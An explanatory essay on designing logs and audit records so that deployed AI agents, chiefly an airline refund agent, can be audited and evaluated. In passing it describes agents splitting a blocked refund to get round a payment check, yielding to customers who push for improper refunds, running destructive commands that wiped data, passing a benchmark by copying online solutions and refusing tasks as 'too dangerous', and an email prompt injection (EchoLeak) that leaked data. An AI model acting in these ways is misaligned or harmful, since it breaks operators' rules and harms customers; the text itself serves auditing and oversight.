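# How the Records Kept by Deployed AI Systems Shape Their Auditing and Evaluation

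## Records, audits and evaluations of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI decision system is software in which a trained model makes or carries out decisions in an organisation's ordinary business. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, airlines use them to handle cancellations, and software firms use them to write and run code. The system produces records while it runs, and most of what anyone can later establish about a particular decision depends on them. Engineers usually choose what to store long before anyone knows what a dispute will be about.

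The loan model is the simple case. It takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) and returns a score, which the bank compares with a cut-off to decide yes or no. One row in a table can hold the whole decision: the inputs, the model's version, the score, the cut-off and the answer. With that row and a copy of the model, the bank can recompute the score years later.

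Agents are harder to record. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing actions and calling tools. The scaffold is the code around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and feedback. A tool call is a request to run something outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The model produces text, often including a passage of reasoning, that revises a plan, takes an action or prepares an answer. The text typically triggers a tool call, and the result or error message feeds into the next step. The loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, which may take a handful of calls or several thousand, so a run doesn't fit in a single row of a log. The same request can also end differently on a second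 try, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

### The refund agent

One example is an airline's customer-service agent that can grant refunds, called the refund agent here. It is broadly based on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks with an automatic score. *τ-bench* simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It gives an agent tools to look up and change bookings, and includes a second language model that plays the customer.

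The agent also gets a written policy, which lets it cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase, or at any time if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers can always cancel, but economy customers can cancel only if they have travel insurance that covers their reason. Customers who complain about a cancelled flight and ask for compensation can get a certificate worth $100 per passenger if they have silver or gold membership, insurance or a business-class seat. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

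The cancellation tool does not check the rules on who may cancel, so it processes improper cancellations the same way as proper ones. The policy includes a warning about this and requires the agent to do the check.

Airlines already run such agents. Delta's *More control, fewer taps* announced in the summer of 2026 that the airline's assistant, now open to every member of its loyalty programme, can cancel an eligible flight within the chat and submit a refund request or issue a credit. The assistant can cancel only whole itineraries. View from the Wing's blog post *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) describes a passenger who wanted to cancel the outbound half of a round trip between New York and Los Angeles and keep the flight home. The assistant replied that the return flight remained booked, but the refund confirmation covered both flights, with all 32,400 miles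 and $11.20 in taxes returned. The post guesses that the assistant either submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket or made a request that Delta's systems treated as one. If Delta kept the tool call and its arguments, that record could show which explanation is correct, which the chat message and receipt cannot.

### What one run can leave behind

A single run of the refund agent can write down a good deal more than the chat and the receipt:

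| Item | For the refund agent | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The standing prompt and the customer's messages | What the airline and the customer had asked for |
| Model and scaffold versions | The model, prompts and tool definitions live that day | Whether a later test concerns the same system |
| Retrieved policy text | The cancellation rules as the agent received them | Whether the agent broke the rule or worked from an outdated one |
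| Reasoning text | The model's working before each step | Whether the insurance condition came up at all |
| Tool calls with arguments | A cancellation request and its reservation number | What the agent asked other systems to do |
| Tool results | Fare class and insurance status | Which facts the agent had when it acted |
| Refused attempts | A refund that a payment check blocked, and the retry | Whether the final action got round a control |
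| Human approvals | The approver, the time and the details on screen | Who shares responsibility |
| Outcome | The amount paid, the final booking and the last message | Whether the customer got an accurate account |

Timestamps, error codes and counts of the text processed usually come along as metadata.

The model's instructions come from several places. The airline may write one part, the maker of the scaffold another and the model's provider a third. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this can make it difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw.

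Refused attempts and approvals are easy to leave out, because a log of successful actions looks complete without them. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked, the retry with altered content, and the human approval on the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. The refund agent would raise the same doubt if a check blocked a $600 refund and the agent then paid out $300 twice.

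Other evidence comes from outside the run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists system documentation and information about the tools alongside activity logs, partly because investigators may need to reconstruct or re-simulate an incident. If the airline changed its cancellation tool the day before complaints began, the change log is more useful to investigators than any one conversation. Developers and deployers hold most of this material, and some of it, such as customers' messages, is sensitive.

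### Logs, transcripts and audit records

A log is any record that a system produces while it runs, which is roughly how Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. A transcript is the ordered log of one agent run, including its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. An audit record is a log entry that someone has designed and protected to serve as evidence for people outside the team that runs the system. Tallam (2026) insists in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that attaching a compliance label to an ordinary log does not make it evidence that an auditor, a regulator or an incident responder can use.

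A record's purpose affects which fields the operator keeps and how well it protects them. An engineer looking for a fault may need only a line showing that the cancellation tool ran and returned no error, and that line doesn't need protection from deletion by colleagues. An auditor needs the reservation, the fare class, the insurance status, the version of the rule and the name of any approver. The entry must also be tamper-evident, so that the auditor can detect later changes.

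A full transcript can therefore fail as an audit record. If the airline's staff can rewrite it without leaving a trace, a passenger in dispute with the airline has little reason to accept it. A short, well-guarded entry, on the other hand, may prove that an improper refund took place without helping an engineer learn how the agent misread the policy.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

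Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when someone can determine whether the system complied with a rule and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the system's property of producing and preserving enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against the rule and naming who or what was responsible.

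Even excellent auditors cannot judge an AI agent's action if the record omits the facts that determine whether it was proper. Suppose an airline's refund agent cancelled an economy ticket five days after purchase and returned the money, and the airline itself had not cancelled the flight. Whether the refund was proper depends on the customer's insurance and reason for cancelling. If the log holds the tool call but no insurance status, the question is undecidable from the record, an outcome that Nian and colleagues include alongside "comply" and "violate" in their account of what a defensible verdict requires. More entries of the same kind would not help, since they would also lack the insurance status. The booking database might supply it, provided nobody has altered the booking since.

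Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share the work. Tallam describes chains in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that calls another agent. Existing authorisation software typically reduces such a chain to one member, usually the latest caller. If the refund agent hands payments to a separate payments agent, a log built that way lists only the payments agent, even though the mistake may be in the instruction it received.

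### How auditing and evaluation depend on each other

An audit examines particular conduct to determine whether a run complied and who was responsible. An evaluation measures how a system behaves over a class of cases, before or after deployment. For example, τ-bench is an evaluation that gives an agent 50 airline tasks. The agent passes a task when the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

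Because a customer-service agent has to get things right every time, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that all of *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would have a pass^5 of only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

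An auditor who finds one wrong refund may be able to establish from the transcript that the agent broke the rule. But a single breach shows only that the rate of such breaches is above zero, and what the airline should do depends heavily on the rate. To estimate it, the auditor could give the agent the same request a hundred times. If the agent grants the refund twice, it has an occasional lapse, which a check in the payment system might catch. If it grants the refund 95 times, the fault probably lies in the prompt or the retrieved policy, and many other customers have probably had the same treatment. The auditor could also estimate the rate by searching the airline's past transcripts for similar requests. Either method is an evaluation, and the Delta case has not reached that stage. View from the Wing points out that a defective automated workflow can damage thousands of bookings identically,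 whereas a careless human agent damages one at a time, but one passenger's report cannot show whether other bookings were affected.

Evaluators depend on records just as much, first to know what a score measured. An agent can pass a τ-bench task while breaching policy. Yao and colleagues note that it may make the right change without first getting the customer's explicit yes, and the final database will look the same. A fail can also be misleading. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks, they found faults in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy; in eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Leaving those tasks out raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so much of the agents' apparent weakness came from faults in the test.

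In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy by granting an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference, which the scores don't show, could well matter more than the scores to an airline choosing between the two.

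Records from actual use are also the best guide to which cases occur. The tasks in τ-bench were written for the test, and only some of them involve an insistent customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent breaks the policy in 1% of ordinary conversations and 20% of those with an insistent customer. If one customer in twenty insists, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. If three in ten insist, it is 6.7%. A test can measure both rates, but the share of insistent customers has to come from the airline's logs. That share may rise as customers learn that insisting works.

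### Four positions on records

Tallam and Nian and colleagues argue that engineers should design records around the questions auditors will ask, because nobody can recover a field that the system never captured. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read the logs in every agent evaluation, because a score alone cannot show how an agent achieved it. A third approach is to focus on testing the running system, because an operator's records cover only what the operator chose to store. A fourth is to keep fewer records, because full transcripts accumulate personal data that can leak or be used for purposes the customer never agreed to.

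An airline could follow all four up to a point, but they differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can re-run past behaviour by giving the system an old situation again after the model, the tools and the bookings have changed. The second is what anyone can learn from one system's logged decisions about another system that never faced those customers. The third is whether anyone should believe the record, given that the operator, and sometimes the agent itself, may have been able to change it.

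## The case for designing records around the questions an audit will ask

The case for building in auditability before deployment starts with the verdict an auditor will eventually have to deliver. Nian and colleagues divide a defensible verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the supporting record from alteration. Each part depends on a different condition, and a record can meet four of them and still fail the fifth.

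| Part of the verdict | Condition | What the refund agent's record would need |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Action recoverability | The amount, reservation and recipient of each refund |
| Its context | Lifecycle coverage | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers |
| Compliance | Policy checkability | Every field that the refund rules depend on |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the person who began the task to the system that paid |
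| Protection of the record | Evidence integrity | A way to detect later changes |

A record covers an action if it contains anything about it. The action is recoverable only if the record also keeps the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect. Nian and colleagues measure the two separately. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the average share of needed fields kept for the actions that appear. An auditor needs both measures to judge a record. For example, if an auditor needs five fields for each refund, and an airline's log lists all 1,000 refunds but keeps only one of those fields, the reservation number, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 20%. If the airline instead logged 600 of the refunds with all five fields, coverage would be 60% and fidelity 100%.

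The two similar measures for context are the share of a run's phases that the record shows and the total length of the phases it misses. A log that misses one phase in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand. Even with both measures, an auditor can't tell whether a missing phase took place. If a log shows no approval phase, perhaps nobody approved the refund, or perhaps the system failed to record the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

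An operator then sets a minimum for each measure, and the system counts as auditable if it meets all of them. The paper gives no guidance on how to set them, which presumably depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

### Why one missing field can be enough

If the airline added a rule that refunds above $500 need prior approval, an auditor checking a $600 refund would need the amount, the approval, and the order in which approval and payment happened. Nian and colleagues call such rules structural policies because a machine could check them from recorded fields. They prove that a structural policy is undecidable from the record if some required field appears in none of the entries that could help decide it, including those for any approval step.

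To decide the policy, the auditor pools the fields that survive from all the relevant steps, and the pool must contain every field the policy requires. Pooling only combines what the entries already contain. If a required field is missing from every entry, it is also missing from the pool, so the auditor can reach neither "comply" nor "violate".

This follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues admit that it is "not a deep result". It matters because it holds however many entries the log contains. If the airline logs a million refunds above $500 but has no field for approval, the log can't show whether any of them complied.

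The proposition simplifies by treating the required fields as a fixed list, when they can depend on the case. With a log that records amounts but no approvals, an auditor can still clear every refund of $500 or less, because the approval rule doesn't apply to them. An auditor can also identify some violations without every field. For example, if an economy passenger without insurance cancelled a week after purchase, and the airline had not cancelled the flight, the refund was improper whatever the passenger's reason. Approvals missing from the log may also be in the finance department's own system. A missing field therefore sometimes matters less than the proposition suggests, but if nobody recorded approvals anywhere, the auditor cannot decide the $600 case.

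An empty approval field is different from a missing one. If the payment system always writes the field and leaves it blank when nobody approved the refund, a blank next to a $600 refund is evidence of a violation. Designing the record this way takes little work, but the airline has to do it before the refund happens.

Records should be designed early because gaps in them are hard to fix after the agent has run. Before deployment, engineers can inspect the code and notice that the cancellation tool writes no log entry, but they can't see how the agent will behave. While the agent runs, software can both observe its actions and write protected records of them. Afterwards, investigators have only the evidence that survived. They can sign an old log today, but the signature can't show that nobody edited the log last week.

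Nian and colleagues argue that the record is still necessary when a payment system blocks unapproved refunds, because a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of who made it. If the agent split a $600 refund into two payments, a check on single payments would also miss it, and only a record linking the two would reveal it.

The general idea is older than AI agents. Tallam traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic principles of secure system design, one of which is that a system should reliably record any compromise it cannot prevent. Joshua Kroll and colleagues applied similar thinking to automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They proposed that an organisation commit cryptographically to its decision rule in advance, so that it could later prove it had applied the same rule to everyone without publishing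 the rule. Kroll later developed the wider principle of traceability, which also covers how and why people built a system. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh drew on administrative law in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) to argue for targeted records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the consequences of its decisions. Agents make the problem harder mainly because they choose their own steps, so engineers cannot list every decision point in advance.

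### Evidence for the argument

Nian and colleagues back the argument with three studies, all of which use tools that they built themselves.

A scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, tested whether current agents leave the material an audit needs. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept a model's output without validating it. The paper uses these security flaws as a proxy for auditability, on the reasoning that a system with unvalidated inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions.

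The link is plausible but loose, since a project could validate its inputs badly and still log them well. The count also calls for some caution, because only 134 of the findings fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 raw findings, but automatic triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose. The 617 findings are reasonable evidence of weak security in public agent code, but they are poor evidence of how many agents could pass an audit and provide no evidence about commercial systems.

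Aegis is a firewall that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed record with the full arguments, the output and the policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it delayed each call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and by 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. A run with 1,000 tool calls would take about eight seconds longer.

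This is good evidence that speed is no obstacle to checking and recording every call, but it doesn't account for storage, engineering time or the work of deciding which fields to keep. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If such errors are independent, a conversation with ten tool calls has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, which an airline would notice. The checking causes these false alarms, though, and an operator could keep the records without it. Aegis identifies the component that made the call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it.

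The last study tests implicit execution tracing, a method for cases where logs are missing altogether. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage of a shared text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0 to 4.17% for the baseline methods.

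Nian and colleagues call the lower figure "non-trivial", but picking at random among four agents would be right 25% of the time, and among six about 17%. If the score is a simple share of correct answers, the method did little better than chance. However, the baselines scored well below chance, so the measure may be stricter than that, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The method can also recover only authorship. It might show whether the refund agent or the payments agent wrote the explanation to the customer, but not whether anyone approved the refund. Even this takes planning, because engineers must install the method before the text is produced.

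Together, the studies suggest that the proposal is practical, but they don't show that it improves audits. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried a full audit of any deployed system with known violations through to a verdict.

### The container fallacy

An airline might collect detailed traces, sign them, and conclude that it is ready for an audit. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this inference the container fallacy, which is treating the existence of an evidence container, such as a trace or ledger, as proof that it holds the evidence needed to answer the question. The mistake is tempting because the container usually holds evidence for a related question. A firewall log may prove that the firewall allowed a call to the booking database, and a reader can easily assume it also shows what the call did to the booking.

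Solozobov's remedy is to judge evidence against one question about one decision at a time. The method checks eight properties:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what operation the system requested, allowed or blocked
- which policy applied
- what the decision rested on
- which data and resources it touched
- which versions of the model, prompt and tools were live
- how strongly anyone can verify all this

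Each property then falls into one of five categories. It is fully fillable if the evidence supplies all of it, and partially fillable if the evidence supplies some of it. It is structurally unfillable if the system never captured the evidence or lost it at a boundary between systems, and conflicting if two sources disagree. The model's internal reasoning counts as opaque, so the method examines what information the agent had and what it had permission to do, and doesn't try to explain the decision.

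Public accounts of three incidents identify the actor and the action, but do not establish which policy or permissions authorised the action. In February 2026, a session with the coding agent Claude Code ran a command that wiped the course platform of DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator restored from backups. The other two incidents involved a production database at Replit and a destructive shell command from the coding tool Cursor.

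Solozobov's software merges the first two properties, which leaves seven, and gives each incident the same score of 57.1%. Two properties are full, two are partial and get half credit, two are unfillable and get none, and reasoning is marked opaque but gets full credit: (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 7. Full credit for opaque reasoning is generous, since every system receives it, and without that property the score would be 3/6, or 50%. The half credit is a default that Solozobov has not calibrated. The scores reflect what outsiders could learn from public reports, so the companies' own logs may well have held more.

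Solozobov also ran the method on 140 synthetic scenarios. A conventional system with explicit rules scored 100%. Single agents averaged 85.0% when they stayed within one software environment and 71.1% when they crossed into others. Groups of agents averaged 67.5% and 53.6%, respectively. Agents with human approval steps did best among the agent setups, at 94.3% and 79.3%, because an approval ties the action to a named person. The ordering makes sense, but Solozobov wrote both the scenarios and the scoring software, and states that both encode the expected pattern. The figures therefore show that the method runs and gives consistent answers, but they don't estimate how real deployments would fare.

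*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a follow-up, measures the fallacy more directly. It uses 64 synthetic cases built from eight kinds of evidence, each either complete or damaged in one of seven ways, such as removing the policy records or keeping only the final action. A rule that accepted any case with a trace wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases, and a rule that looked for a ledger did so in 50%. These rates depend on how many damaged cases the benchmark contains, so they can't show how often real auditors make the mistake. A scorer that checked individual properties never made it, but a scorer that always answered "insufficient" wouldn't either, and the property-checking scorer's average accuracy on those properties was only 56.25%.

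Evidence about actual products is more useful here, although there is less of it. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compared the trace formats of several vendors and protocols. An auditor could fully recover the policy behind a decision from the Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI formats. The Anthropic format, the Google Vertex format and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, had no place to record it. If an airline adopted one of these three and added nothing, its records would lack the policy behind every refund from the first one onward, and the airline probably would not realise that it had made this choice. Solozobov suggests a commercial reason for such gaps, which is that buyers can see permission prompts and spending limits when they choose a product, whereas a stored approval is useful only after something has gone wrong.

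The maturity model ranks deployments on five levels. At the first, staff assemble evidence by hand when somebody challenges a decision. At the second, the organisation has documents and committees but still reconstructs decisions by hand. At the third, the system captures the named properties as it runs. At the fourth, the operator tests its records against a set of audit questions, and at the fifth, it keeps monitoring whether the records still pass. A deployment's overall level is that of the weakest property the questions depend on, so excellent identity records can't make up for missing policy records. The fourth level seems the most practical part of the scheme. Before launch, the airline could stage a few dozen refunds, some of them improper, and ask a colleague who did not build the agent to judge each one from the log alone.

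### Records for finding a cause

Whether a refund broke a rule is one question, and why the agent paid it is another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* starts from the second and borrows from accident investigation in aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. It sorts causes into three types, and matches each to the information that would test it. Applied to the refund agent, the matching looks roughly like this:

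| Type of cause | Example | Information that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor: training, standing prompt or scaffold | A new standing prompt leaves out the insurance condition | Standing prompts, scaffold logs, system documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factor: task, tools or information | The booking tool returns an outdated fare class | Customer messages, retrieved content, tool versions, tool state and errors |
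| Cognitive error: a visible flaw in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent retrieves "no insurance" and grants an insurance refund anyway | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

Reasoning text, responses and timestamps can be relevant to all three types. The term "cognitive error" describes a pattern in the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. Reasoning text needs to be interpreted with some care because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

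The types often combine. An outdated fare class might mislead the agent only because the scaffold doesn't check the date of the data. Investigators who had only the transcript would find the wrong fare class and might stop there. With the scaffold's change log, they could also find that somebody had removed the check.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what happens without such information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Outsiders can tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters let the instructions in and the data out, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those failures would probably need different remedies. To tell them apart and judge whether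 the patch was adequate, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the patch's change log.

The paper separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should hold in reserve. A report would include the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and redacted logs. The company would hold in reserve the complete inputs and outputs of every component for a default period, and for longer where the stakes are high or an investigation begins. It would also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Some of this information does not appear in any transcript. For instance, if an agent works through a browser, its logs may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

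A compliance audit under the $500 rule would need little of this, so a record designed narrowly around the auditor's questions can omit what an investigator needs. Designers therefore have reason to consult both before choosing a format.

### Proposed common formats

If every airline designs its own records, an outside auditor has to learn a new format for each one and may be unable to follow a chain of agents that crosses company boundaries. Several authors have proposed common formats as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An Internet-Draft has no authority as a standard and expires after six months unless its authors update it.

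*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and a link that makes later changes detectable. Blocked attempts can be recorded with the outcome "denied". To protect privacy, the format stores a tool call's arguments only as a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that does not reveal the original. A reference to the policy behind a decision and a note that a human intervened are both optional.

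An airline could follow this format fully and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether the $500 rule was followed, because the amount would exist only inside the fingerprint and no mandatory field records an approval. The airline could add fields for both, or keep the original arguments in another system and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them, but the format requires neither.

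Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, start closer to the auditor's questions. They observe that a conventional log might register only that a payment went through, with no link to what the user wanted or who approved it. Their draft has four types of record:

- interaction records, for prompts and approvals
- action records, for what took effect at the tool or service
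- delegation records, for authority passed from one party to another
- authorization transition records, for changes in permission over time, including approvals and expiries

The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. For a $600 refund, the payment service would record the amount it received, and a transition record would show whether an approval was in force at that moment. The auditor would not have to rely on the agent's account of either. However, the scheme works only if all the parties pass the identifier along.

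Sharif's draft, dated 29 March 2026, was due to expire on 29 September. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is still changing, and its September revision runs until March 2027. Supporters have also asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, and their request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the work to be done. Another Internet-Draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), proposes its own session record and a package of evidence for regulators. An airline that wants a settled format will have to wait, but it could adopt the four record types now at little risk.

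### Questions that nobody foresaw

The obvious objection to this approach is that nobody can list every question a future audit will ask. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that its list of causes is incomplete and that new kinds of incident may involve factors nobody has yet identified. If designers can record only what they anticipate, the approach would seem to fail in the most surprising cases, which may also be the most important.

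One reply is that many of the questions are already known. The airline wrote its refund policy before it launched the agent, and each clause names the facts it depends on, such as the time of purchase, the cabin class, the insurance status or the reason for cancelling. Engineers can check the log's design against the policy to make sure it will hold each fact. Leaving out the insurance status would be careless, because the policy already shows that an audit will need it.

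To help answer questions outside the written rules, the airline can keep the complete inputs and outputs of each component. An investigator could then look for things that no designer had in mind, such as whether refunds rise after the wording of a greeting changes. However, this gives up some of the efficiency of designing records around questions, and it means storing more personal data. The records would also lack facts that never passed through the system, such as a manager's approval by phone.

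Tallam replies differently, arguing that partial evidence can still set limits on what a system did. In Tallam's architecture, an agent has only the permissions that every party in its chain of delegation also holds. Suppose the payment system refuses any single refund above $500 without an approval token. An auditor with half the log missing could still rule out an unapproved $600 refund, provided the payment system enforced the limit throughout, but could not rule out two refunds of $300. This is a useful fallback, but a limit on what could have happened is much weaker than a finding about what did, and Tallam gives a structural argument for such limits but no formal proof.

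Operators can also add fields to their records after each incident, once investigators learn what was missing. This improves later audits but doesn't help the people harmed in the first incident. That is probably tolerable when the harm is a few improper refunds, but it is a poor plan for an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its data.

These replies work best for rules that can be checked against fields in a record. Nian and colleagues limit their proposition to such rules and list rules about meaning as an open problem. When Delta's assistant told a passenger that her flight home remained booked, the questions were whether the message was true and whether she could reasonably rely on it. A record can preserve the message and the state of the booking, but someone still has to read the conversation to answer those questions.

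## The case for reading the logs in every agent evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to do that kind of reading routinely, before an agent serves customers. They argue that an airline that picks an agent for its high benchmark score assumes that the score reflects real skill, that the skill will carry over to the airline's own customers, and that the agent won't do anything unacceptable in the process. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the agent passes every task, and evaluators can't check them from a list of passes and fails.

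Cybench is a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to recover a hidden string of text. Its scores were a poor guide to skill because some agents passed by finding the strings in solutions that people had posted online. Scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, an overly strict check on numerical answers caused the score to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

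One argument for reading logs is that a solution can pass a test without being useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, often because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's standards. This is a good reason not to rely on pass rates, but a weaker reason to read logs, since a maintainer can judge a bug fix from the submitted code.

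The safety example does need a record of the agent's actions. Levy and colleagues studied web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy, and found policy violations in nearly 40% of the tasks the agents completed successfully. As with the skipped confirmations in τ-bench, the final state can look the same whether or not the agent followed the policy.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

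In their own study of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To find faulty tasks, they first looked for those that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. When better agents fail more often, the answer key may be wrong. They then gave two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the transcripts of failed runs along with the airline's policy and the expected answer. A failure counted against the task only if the agent had complied with the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and if a fault in the task was the best explanation. Finally, people checked each task.

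This produced their list of 25 faulty tasks. Five require the agent to cancel a booking it is not allowed to cancel, so an agent that correctly refuses the refund fails the task. In another, the customer wants to cancel a reservation but doesn't say which one. One task relies on an upgrade tool that changes the ticket's price but not the cabin.

Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. If the first figure covers all 50 tasks, agents averaged 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%, on the removed tasks. Removing half of a test will roughly double the average whenever agents score close to zero on that half, whether or not the tasks are faulty. The search also began with tasks that agents almost never passed, which made a large rise likely. The evidence that the tasks were faulty therefore comes from the 25 individual diagnoses rather than the doubling, which is mostly arithmetic.

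Those diagnoses look fairly solid. Anyone can check them by comparing the answer key with the written policy, and a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also flagged here. The two lists agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Even after the correction, the agents were not reliable. On sound tasks, their average chance of succeeding five times in a row was only 40%.

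The fourfold gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash in how often they gave in to insistent customers does not depend on that arithmetic. A language model read the conversations and counted a case only if a clear rule applied, the customer pushed for an exception, and the agent broke the rule to grant it. The ratio is probably imprecise because there were only 13 such tasks, and both models are old.

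### From a question to a scanner

Few evaluators can read every transcript by hand. Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a seven-step procedure for automating part of the work: define the purpose, organise the logs in a database, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method for finding a pattern in logs, whether it applies a fixed rule or uses a language model.

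The researchers' worked example began when models scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises, including Cybench, and they wanted to know whether the evaluation had gone wrong. They removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts, and read some of the low-scoring ones. In several, the agent had refused a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway through. A refusal counts as a failure even if the agent could have completed the task, so the researchers narrowed their question to refusals.

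A first search of the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases, but the models worded their refusals in varied ways, especially across different generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. Such a search could also raise false alarms, for example when an agent calls a command dangerous and then runs it.

The researchers then wrote instructions for a language model to sort transcripts into four categories: the agent earnestly attempted the task, refused in part but still made meaningful progress, avoided the task without openly refusing, or refused persistently and never tried. The model had to read whole transcripts because some agents refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, it sometimes continued the hacking exercise in the transcript instead of classifying it, so the researchers made the instructions clearer.

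To validate a scanner, researchers compare its labels with human labels on a sample of transcripts. The sample should include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, so that researchers can find what it missed. Ideally, the human labellers shouldn't see the scanner's answers. One careful person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but judgements of tone or harm need several people, and researchers should report how much they agree.

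Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the scanner flags. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and 23 of them were among the 25 that people confirmed. Its precision was 23/35, or 66%, and its recall was 23/25, or 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, with 73% precision and 96% recall. If Kirgis and colleagues had relied on one model alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks with GPT-5 or 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recall figures may also be somewhat too high, because the people started from an automated list of possibly faulty tasks.

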